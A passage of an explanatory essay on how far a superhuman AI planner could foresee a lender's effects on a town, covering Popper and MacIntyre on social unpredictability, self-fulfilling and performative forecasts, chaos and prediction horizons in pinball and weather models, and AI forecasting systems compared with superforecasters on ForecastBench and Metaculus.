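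The argument is about forecasters predicting their own results, so it does not fully apply to a planner that knows more than the society it studies. Suppose the planner has already worked out a cheap way to check small firms' accounts, which people would otherwise find in about eight years. The planner can forecast that discovery because it has already made the same discovery. A planner that thinks a hundred times faster than people could often be in this position.

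A superhuman planner could not always work out future discoveries in advance, because some need more than thought. Amodei points out that experiments on cells, animals and people take time that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that many have to be done in sequence. If a discovery depends on the results of a five-year trial, the planner has to wait for them. It also has to predict when people will make a discovery and what they will do with it, which is harder than knowing what the discovery will be.

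Popper's argument applies in full to the planner's own discoveries and to those of its equals. A planner would have to do about a year of the same thinking to find out what an equally fast planner will conclude next year, so the answer would come too late to be a forecast. Suppose ten discoveries will reshape lending over the next decade, and a planner can anticipate six in ten of those that people make but none of those that its equals make. It would foresee six if people made all ten, but on average only about one if its equals made eight of them. A society with many superhuman planners could therefore be harder for each of them to predict than today's society would be for a single one.

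Popper thought some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument applies most strongly to forecasts that reach far enough ahead for new knowledge to matter. The lender can work out what it will save on wages next year without knowing what anyone will invent.

### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

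In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives four reasons why social life is unpredictable. The first comes from Karl Popper. MacIntyre's example is the wheel, which nobody could have predicted before its invention, because describing it accurately enough would have meant inventing it.

MacIntyre's second reason is that people cannot predict their own choices before they have made them. An observer may be able to predict those choices, but cannot predict the observer's own, which may affect the people being watched. The lender's planner would be in this position if it kept managing the credit model. Frequent corrections can make up for poor prediction, but a planner that intends to make them every week for ten years does not yet know what they will be. The more a plan relies on later corrections, the less the planner can say in its summary about what will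 happen.

AI Impacts doubts that a planner could predict people in detail by simulating them. It argues that some brain activity is chaotic, and that in those respects even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. It accepts that people are clearly predictable in other ways, and that statistical predictions may still be possible.

Third, social life resembles a game in which players try to predict each other while hiding their own intentions, and they often play several such games at once. Suppose the lender gains by opening an office wherever a rival is absent, and the rival gains by following the lender. If there are two towns of equal value, each does best to choose between them at random, and no outsider can then predict either choice more than half the time. A much cleverer planner could exploit a rival that failed to randomise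 properly, but it would have no such advantage over a rival with an equally good planner.

The fourth source of unpredictability is accident. MacIntyre's examples are Napoleon's cold at Waterloo and the length of Cleopatra's nose. A planner could give sensible odds that some accident will disrupt a plan, as an insurer does for fires, but it could not list the specific accidents in a summary.

MacIntyre also says that much of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, and statistics about large groups are often stable even when nobody can explain them. His four sources of unpredictability rule out complete foresight, but they do not show what share of a plan's systemic effects a planner would miss.

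### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Merton's list of causes ended with predictions that fail because people hear them. Predictions can also come true because people hear them. Merton's "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948) describes a sound bank that collapses because its depositors hear that it is about to collapse and withdraw their money. According to AI Impacts, markets are hard to predict partly because people profit by finding patterns in them and acting on what they find. If a planner published a reliable forecast that the shares of a town's main employer would fall next month, investors would sell today.

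The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. His example was an election poll. Some voters join the side that seems to be winning (the bandwagon effect), while others move towards the side that seems to be losing. The pollster can allow for both by looking for a forecast that will be right once voters have reacted to it.

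Take an invented case with a bandwagon effect. If the pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will get a share $p$ of the vote, the candidate actually gets

$$v(p) = 0.48 + 0.3\,(p - 0.5)$$

A forecast of 50% therefore produces a vote of 48%. If the pollster publishes 48% instead, the candidate loses a few more supporters and gets 47.4%. The self-consistent forecast, which comes true when published, satisfies $v(p) = p$. This gives $p = 0.33 + 0.3p$, so $p = 0.33/0.7$, or about 47.1%.

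The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a more general result in the same year. They assumed that the forecaster could predict the outcome correctly if nobody heard the forecast, and knew how people would react if they did hear it. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast and stays within fixed limits, then at least one forecast would come true if published. In an election, for example, a forecast that a candidate will get 0% of the vote cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. Since the actual vote share varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%.

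The result counters the claim that publication alone makes social prediction impossible. But Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the private forecast was already correct, so the result does not show that anyone can predict societies. It also does not establish how people will react, and misjudging their reaction can cause a larger error than ignoring it. Suppose the pollster expects the bandwagon effect above and publishes 47.1%, but voters favour the underdog just as strongly, so that 0.3 should have been −0.3. The candidate then gets 48.9%, and the forecast is wrong by 1.7 points. If the pollster had published the plain 48%, the error would have been 0.6 points.

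Reactions also have to be continuous. That is a reasonable assumption for a large electorate, because different voters change their minds at different points, but a single powerful reader can react abruptly. For example, a regulator might block the lender's plan if the summary gives it a better than even chance of going ahead, and otherwise leave it alone. The regulator would then block the plan if the summary put the chance at 70% and let it go ahead at 40%, so any probability the planner publishes will be badly wrong.

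In other cases, more than one forecast can be correct. If a bank publicly forecasts that 2% of depositors will withdraw their money this week, perhaps 2% do, and if it forecasts 95%, perhaps 95% do. A planner that promised only to be accurate could therefore still choose which of the two came true.

### Learning the reaction by trial

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), a group of computer scientists, studied this problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data that it is supposed to predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a model, $D(\theta)$ for the population as it behaves once people face that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a person $z$. They distinguish two kinds of good model:

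$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model makes the fewest errors on the population that results from its own use, so retraining it on new data changes nothing. An optimal model makes the fewest errors when each possible model is judged on the population that would result from using it. The two can differ. The lender's model might end up relying on the number of a borrower's bank accounts, adjusted for the extra ones applicants now open. A model based on years of rent payments, which are harder to fake, might make fewer errors. Ordinary retraining does not involve searching for such a model, because each round treats applicants' current behaviour as fixed.

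Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had to know the reaction in advance. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining can find a stable model without that knowledge, if the error function is well behaved and people react weakly enough to changes in the model. In the election example, suppose a pollster could hold the same election repeatedly, publishing each result as the next forecast. The forecast would go from 48% to 47.4%, then 47.2%, and approach 47.1%, because each error is 0.3 times the one before. If the reaction were −1.2 instead of 0.3, a correct forecast would still exist, at about 49.1%, but the same procedure would take the forecast from 48% to 50.4%, then 47.5%, then 51.0%, moving further from the correct forecast each time.

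Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a credit model with applicants who changed their data to suit it. Repeated retraining produced a stable model when the applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly. This is encouraging for one part of the lender's plan, because the lender can retrain its model every quarter and watch what borrowers do. It does not help with one-time decisions, such as dismissing the loan officers.

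### When the forecast is a plan's summary

A summary of the lender's plan is also a public forecast if the people it describes can read it. Suppose the summary has to state what share of the loan officers will resign before they have handed over their work. If they hear no forecast, 10% will resign. If they hear one, some will leave before their colleagues take the best jobs elsewhere, and the share who resign will be 10% plus 0.6 times the published figure. If the planner published its private forecast of 10%, 16% would resign. The only forecast that would still be correct after publication is 25%.

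A planner could find that figure only if it knew how strongly the officers would react, and nobody has dismissed these officers before. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the self-consistent forecast would be 50%. If the planner then published 25%, 30% would leave. Its forecast would be only five points off, but the announcement would have tripled the number of resignations.

The lender could avoid this by showing the summary only to the board. The private forecast of 10% would then be right, as long as nobody leaked it. But the officers and their customers, who know most about what the branches would lose, could no longer point out what the planner had missed.

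The board may also react to the forecast, as it is supposed to. If it reads that a quarter of the officers will leave early, it may offer them a bonus to stay. If the bonus works, the forecast turns out to be wrong because the board acted on it. The planner can be clearer by stating how many officers would leave if the board adopted the plan unchanged, but once the board has paid the bonus, nobody can check that figure against what happened.

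## How far more precision extends a forecast of a chaotic system

Many doubts about long-range foresight rest on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties. A superhuman planner would probably measure the present more accurately than any analyst, so its forecasts would start with smaller errors. How much further ahead it could see depends on how fast those errors grow. Physicists can calculate that rate for a pinball and estimate it for the weather, but nobody has measured it for a bank or a town.

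### The horizon formula

Suppose that a forecaster's estimate of a system's present state is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the initial error. In a chaotic system the error grows, on average, by the same factor in every unit of time. After a time $t$ it is

$$\text{error}(t) = \delta\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the error growth rate, which depends on the system. Let $\Delta$ be the tolerated error, the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The forecast lasts until a time $T$ at which $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Dividing by $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

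$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If $\Delta$ is the typical error of the historical average, $T$ is the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than that average.

The error doubles every $(\ln 2)/\lambda$. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast horizon by $(\ln 1000)/\lambda$, or about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Making it a million times smaller adds only about twenty doubling times. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* calls this logarithmic returns.

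Logarithmic returns can still be valuable when errors grow slowly. A thousandfold gain in precision extends a forecast by about ten doubling times, which is ten days if errors double every day and fifty years if they double every five years. The gain also matters more to a forecaster who starts from a rough estimate. If a forecast is useful until it is 50% out, an analyst whose figures are 10% out can forecast 2.3 doubling times ahead, and a planner with figures a thousand times better can forecast 12.3, more than five times as far. If the analyst's figures were only 0.001% out, the analyst could forecast 15.6 doubling times ahead and the planner 25.6. Social data are usually closer to the rough case, which supports expecting a lot from a stronger planner.

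The formula also overestimates how far ahead a forecaster can predict, because it assumes that she knows the system's rules exactly and that nothing disturbs the system from outside. If her rules are slightly wrong, each step of the forecast adds new errors that a better measurement of the starting point does not remove.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger derived his limit of about twelve bounces for a simplified pinball table. Three discs of radius $R = 2$ cm stand in a triangle with gaps of $L = 5$ cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Let $b$ be how far off-centre the ball approaches a disc, and $\theta$ the angle at which it strikes the surface, where $\theta = 0$ is a head-on collision.

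1. The geometry of the circle gives $b = R\sin\theta$. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance $db$ apart therefore strike at angles that differ by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$.
2. A ball leaves the disc at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now differ in direction by $2\,d\theta$.
3. Each ball travels at least $L$ before it reaches another disc. By then the gap between the paths is at least $2L\,d\theta$, which equals $2L\,db/(R\cos\theta)$.
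4. Since $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least $2L/R$, which is 5.

Suppose the two paths start $10^{-10}$ metres apart, about the diameter of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply that gap by at least $5^{12}$, or 244 million, which makes it at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits a disc in the centre, the other misses it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer if we count time in bounces, with $\lambda = \ln 5$ and a tolerated error of 2 cm. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of 3.3 bounces. An instrument a million times more precise, accurate to the width of an atom, allows 11.9, a gain of 8.6 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out going much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better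 cameras and a better-made table might beat people at forecasts eight bounces ahead, but even with atomic precision it could not predict the thirteenth bounce.

### A horizon that better measurement cannot extend

Without quantum mechanics, a forecaster could in principle predict a pinball's path as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this is impossible even in principle for some fluids, such as the atmosphere, which has gusts inside clouds inside storms. Two almost identical states of such a fluid would become as different as two states picked at random within a limited time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in Tim Palmer's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, 2024).

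The reason is that small motions go wrong faster than large ones, and their errors then spread upwards. Take some invented numbers. Errors the size of a storm need six days to ruin the forecast for a continent. Errors half that size need three days to grow to the size of a storm, errors half as large again need a day and a half to reach the next size up, and so on. A forecaster who can observe everything down to the size of a storm has six days. Each finer set of instruments adds half as much time as the one before:

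$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ days}$$

Four levels of detail allow a forecast of 11.25 days, and adding more levels can't extend it beyond 12. In pinball, by contrast, each halving of the error extends the forecast by the same fraction of a bounce.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz used "the butterfly effect" to mean this absolute barrier rather than the ordinary sensitivity to small errors that simple chaotic systems also have. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz's reasoning requires that errors spread from small scales to large ones and double faster at smaller scales. Scientists accept the general theory more widely than the model Lorenz built it on. The main objection to the model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a distribution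 of energy that may not suit those equations.

### What weather forecasters have found

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters know most of the physics and can check their forecasts every day. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere have become better at forecasting a few days ahead, but after about ten days they do worse than historical climate data. The improvement over the years appears to have been linear. They guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder. The horizon formula would also give linear improvement if forecasters halved their initial error at regular intervals, because each halving would add one doubling time to the forecast.

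Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured how fast errors grow in ICON, a physics-based weather model, by running it several times from slightly different starting conditions and tracking how the winds diverged. When the starting differences are as large as today's measurement errors, the growth rate they report implies that the differences double about every 0.8 days. At that rate, by the formula, a thousandfold gain in precision would add about eight days to the forecast.

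The actual gain was smaller. In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran ICON with ten different sizes of initial error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. They counted a forecast as useful until the differences between runs reached a quarter of their eventual size. The useful time grew as the formula predicts until the initial error had fallen to about a tenth of today's. Each further reduction added less time, and the useful time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This is the pattern Lorenz described, although the result comes from a model of the atmosphere with a grid of 20 km. A version fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly would have needed too much computing to run for the 45 days the experiment required.

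More precision would still extend today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a compatible conclusion from simulations of two winter storms, in which large-scale errors dominated. They suggested that such errors may often limit regional forecasts even without small-scale errors.

AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures up to ten days ahead and run thousands of times faster, but they have not been shown to escape the limit. In the 2023 experiments, tiny errors in the AI model Pangu-Weather grew at almost the same rate as large ones. If the atmosphere behaved this way, forecasters could extend their horizon indefinitely by measuring better, but Selz and Craig concluded that the model misrepresented the atmosphere. In 2026 they tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit. Others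 showed one, but it came from numerical noise, and for two models the noise disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Large-scale errors grew realistically, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small-scale errors poorly. This failure was clearest in NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three models started with small-scale errors already near their maximum size. All of these experiments used forecasts starting on 26 June 2021, so they provide little evidence about how much the limit varies with the weather.

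Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, think the limit itself may be much further away than two weeks. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the AI model GraphCast, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating this hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to reduce the error over 32 days, stayed useful for 27.5 days.

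As Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, this shows that good starting conditions exist but gives no way to find them in time. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Neither model has the fast growth of tiny errors that is supposed to cause the limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, because small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may barely affect the large scales. Running a physics-based model from the adjusted conditions would be a better test, and they propose it as future work.

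In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the AI models are accurate partly because they miss the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out fast, small motions, so the models can learn the average effect of these motions on the large scales without also taking on their errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Part of this drop may occur because the one-hour version has to use its own output as input 24 times as often.

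They found the same trade-off in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on complete data behaved more like the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals. In the models trained on this limited data, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

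A planner might therefore forecast a town's economy better by following averages than by following every borrower, a skill that people may not have used fully. But while leaving out the fast detail improves a forecast within the limit, it gives no reason to think the limit has moved.

### Which firms fail, and how many

A forecaster who can no longer predict a chaotic system's path (the sequence of states it goes through) may still know its statistics (how often it is in each kind of state). If a pinball bounces among three identical discs, nobody can predict which one it will hit on its twentieth bounce. But by then its starting point no longer affects the odds, so among a million balls that last that long, about a third will hit each disc.

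For the lender, the path includes which firms fail and when. Suppose it has 10,000 business borrowers, each with a 20% chance of failing within five years. If the failures are independent, the planner can say with 95% confidence that between 1,920 and 2,080 firms will fail, but it can't name many of them. In a recession the failures would no longer be independent, and the total could rise to 3,000. The planner could still give a sensible range if recessions are about as frequent as they were in the past.

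Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict statistics of this kind better than people can, with two exceptions. These are non-stationary chaos, in which the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and multistable chaos, in which the system has several lasting regimes and its starting point determines which one it enters.

The lender's plan could run into both. Once borrowers and rival lenders have reacted to the credit model, and the lender has retrained it in response, the old failure rate may be a poor guide. A good planner can allow for these changes if they follow a regular course, but if each change depends on accidents in the one before, the planner cannot predict whether the failure rate will settle, or at what level.

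Suppose instead that the town is multistable. If more than 60% of its high street shops are open after the change in lending, the high street recovers and 85% are open in the long run. Otherwise it declines and 30% are open. If the planner thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, its average forecast is 57.5%, which is not a possible long-run outcome.

Precision can be much more useful here than in pinball. If the planner estimates that 64% of the shops will be open and its typical error is four points, there is a 16% chance that the true figure is below the 60% threshold and the street is heading for decline. Cutting the error to one point reduces that chance to almost nothing. A town whose figure is almost exactly 60% stays unpredictable, but most towns may not be so close to that threshold.

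The board also needs to know how the plan would change the statistics, and a planner with an excellent forecasting record may still get this wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple AI models that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce its response to an outside push. The lender's planner could fail the same way. If it learned from decades of loans made by officers, it might forecast failures well while the officers stayed but misjudge what follows their dismissal, because the records never included what the officers knew.

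### Whether the argument carries over to societies

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that their view of long-range planning misuses chaos theory. In many chaotic systems whose possible states are bounded, any uncertainty about the starting point eventually turns into the same stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run probabilities. Once that happens, no information about the start remains, so planning further ahead is useless. But wealth and technology are far from any upper bound, and they have kept growing without settling into a fixed distribution. Kosoy concludes that AI has ample room to outperform people at long-term planning.

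For example, if a plan makes a town 10% richer and its income then grows at the same rate as everyone else's, the town is still 10% richer after fifty years. But in the earlier unemployment example, the effect of a one-time change would fade almost completely within about a decade.

Barak replied that one can separate the predictable part of the future from the chaotic part, which is just noise over the long run. He thinks a relatively simple baseline best approximates the predictable part, even if that part is not stationary. He referred to theorems about Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a set of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so he expects simple ones to account for most of a long-range forecast's accuracy.

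Suppose a forecaster has 21 yes-or-no facts about a town, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the outcome depends on whether most of the facts are "yes", she predicts it correctly about 80% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of "yes" facts is odd or even, she is right 50.5% of the time. This supports Barak, but the result depends on how often the facts are wrong. A planner whose facts were wrong only 1% of the time would get the odd-or-even outcome right 83% of the time.

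Kosoy called Barak's claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous, and added that the world contains processes on many timescales. Fast processes settle into an equilibrium, which influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start from the slow processes and work back to what has to happen sooner. For example, the lender could first decide how much local knowledge it wants to have in twenty years, then work out how many officers it must train each decade.

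Kosoy's argument shows that effects can last, but it doesn't show that a smarter planner would foresee more of them. Steady economic growth is one of the simplest baselines, and anyone can extrapolate it. The advantage Kosoy describes is also in reaching long-term goals, which a planner can often do by adjusting its actions as events unfold, without foreseeing what will happen to everyone else along the way.

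Barak did not show that a simple baseline captures most of what is predictable about a society. The weather models support his view only partly. They do well by leaving out fast detail, but Pangu-Weather is still complex, with about 260 million adjustable numbers learned from 39 years of global data. Social forecasts could also leave out fast detail and still need a complex model, in which case a planner could be far better than people at forecasting the predictable part.

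Both also assume that chaos usefully describes societies, and the evidence for this is indirect. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and non-chaotically in others. They leave open whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different behaviour, and say it is harder to prove anything about the unpredictability of messy systems. Extending the findings from neurons to a town's economy is another long step. Lorenz's mechanism might apply to societies, since a chance conversation can change a firm and a firm can change a town. But small disturbances would still need to grow faster than large ones and spread to larger scales, and institutions often stop them from spreading. For example, a rival bank can contain a credit model's small mistake by lending to the firm that the model rejected.

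The difficulty of predicting social outcomes is not evidence of chaos either. In the unemployment example, an error in measuring today's rate shrinks by 30% a year, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow. The distant future is uncertain only because of new shocks. In a society like that, a planner would gain almost nothing at long range from measuring the present more precisely, and would have to learn to predict the shocks.

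Weather researchers can separate these causes because they have equations for the atmosphere and can run them twice from nearly the same start. Nobody has such equations for a society. Lorenz (1975) pointed out that, even for the atmosphere, the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability does not give its rate, and the first estimates of the rate came from numerical models. The lender could not get a value of $\lambda$ for the horizon formula by measuring how quickly pairs of towns that were almost identical ten years ago drifted apart, because different shocks would also have driven them apart.

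## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

Testing whether an AI system would foresee a bank's slow effects on a town would take decades, but researchers can test forecasts of events a few weeks or months away. They usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on short-term questions. There is much less evidence about the kind of question a lender's board would ask.

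### Level on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the systems therefore cannot have seen the answers in training. Half the questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from published statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

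*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, the institute estimated a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 0.05. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, particularly in a small sample.

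Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several AI models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. This was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. In early results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

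The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment used to compare them becomes less reliable over time. It adds that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit a tie better than an AI lead. The institute promised to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but does not seem to have published any by early October.

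Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues in *Not So Fast* that the comparison leaves out how superforecasters normally work. In July 2024 they forecast largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They usually discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench may therefore underestimate the best human forecasters. The company also objects that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

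In a February 2026 survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster thought AI systems would beat the 2024 baseline by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Some superforecasters added that this would mean little, partly because so many systems enter that one will eventually succeed by luck. Luck could more easily explain one high score than 17 entries ranking above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

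### The price that every entrant sees

On market questions, the superforecasters saw the market's own probability, and so did most of the AI systems. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis that comes with its code, asked how many entrants improved on it. ForecastBench scores a market question by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (p - o)^2 - (m - o)^2$$

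Here $p$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the market price is 80% and the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, and a forecast equal to the market price scores 0.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The comparison puts entrants at a slight disadvantage, because the market price they saw was ten days older than the one in the formula. Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, with an average of −0.022, followed by the median superforecaster forecast at −0.017. Each result would be significant on its own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it fair to judge these two separately, because other people had singled them out beforehand.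 But the human average covers only 57 questions, so the results give little reason to rank one above the other.

Seeing the market price helps AI models a great deal. ForecastBench's own simple AI models scored 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, and copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models lack the tools of the best entrants, so 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without the price. A planner working for the lender would have no price to use, because there is no market on how fast a bank loses its local knowledge.

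Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market; before the September 2025 cut, for instance, they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the sample is small, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result.

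### Contests on Metaculus

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems took second and fifth place. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a virus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning system in less than 150 hours and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

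In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winning that contest at only 15%. He also warns that luck matters a lot, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. Preseen's system came third in spring, then dropped to fortieth partway through the summer contest. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

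Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by an average of 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they won by 1.25 points, a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.25). This is probably the fairest of the comparisons, since the professionals work as a team and answer the same questions at the same time as the AI systems. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. That projection is based on standard models, and specialised systems tend to be some months ahead of them.

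These results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. So far AI has only caught up with people, which is what we would expect if people are already close to the limit, but also if AI is improving steadily and has just drawn level. A better test would compare AI systems with teams of people who have simple tools, on geopolitical questions alone, with enough questions to make luck unimportant. Alexander expects the trend to show within a year who is right, and to be decisive within two.

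### How much room is left above people

A 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues gives one reason to expect little more progress in forecasting. The study compared prediction markets with simple statistical models of American football games and box office revenue, as Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* recounts. The football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, and the film model used the number of screens and Google search traffic. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves now argues that such simple models may already be close to the best possible.

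In his reply, Alexander points out that a small gain can be large compared with other gains. Knowing the two teams' records improved football forecasts by 0.8 percentage points over home advantage alone, and using a market added another 0.4. He also argues that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, with measures such as salary caps that keep teams evenly matched.

The 2010 paper had already addressed this second point. In games between a winning team and a losing one, the best market's typical error was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage stayed small. Alexander finds this unconvincing because the professionals' Brier score on Metaculus is 0.13 better than the score for always answering 50%, compared with a gap of 0.04 in football. But always answering 50% is a very weak baseline for geopolitics, where many questions can be answered from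 historical rates alone, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so a large gap over that baseline does not show how much skill adds to a simple model.

Alexander then makes three rough estimates of the ceiling. He uses a Metaculus scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best AI systems about 30 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Each estimate assumes that AI will surpass the best human forecasters by the same margin as some earlier advance surpassed what came before it. From this he works out the average probability such an AI would give to events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen.

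| Earlier advance | AI's highest score | Average forecast, if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading team | 65 | 56% |
| From top human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

When the average probability given to events that happen rises from 50% to 54%, forecasts on individual questions move further from 50%. A calibrated forecaster who says 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half will have given 64% to about 64% of the events that happen and 36% to the rest, which averages 54%. An average of 62% would require forecasts of about 75% and 25%. A board might well decide differently if it saw a 25% risk instead of the 50% it had expected.

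Alexander admits that his method is very rough. Some of his conversions were back-of-the-envelope calculations done with help from AI, and he took Samotsvety's score partly from a track record that the team uses to advertise itself. There is also no clear reason to expect forecasting to have as much room for improvement as chess. He gives about a 70% chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and a 30% chance that they will level off at or slightly above the best human level. By his figures, they were improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would pass the professionals in about six months and reach a score of 56 in about two and a half years.

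Earlier improvements in human forecasting are another reason to be cautious about declaring a limit. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had tested only the ordinary forecasters might have mistaken their performance for the limit.

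### Forecasting what a decision would cause

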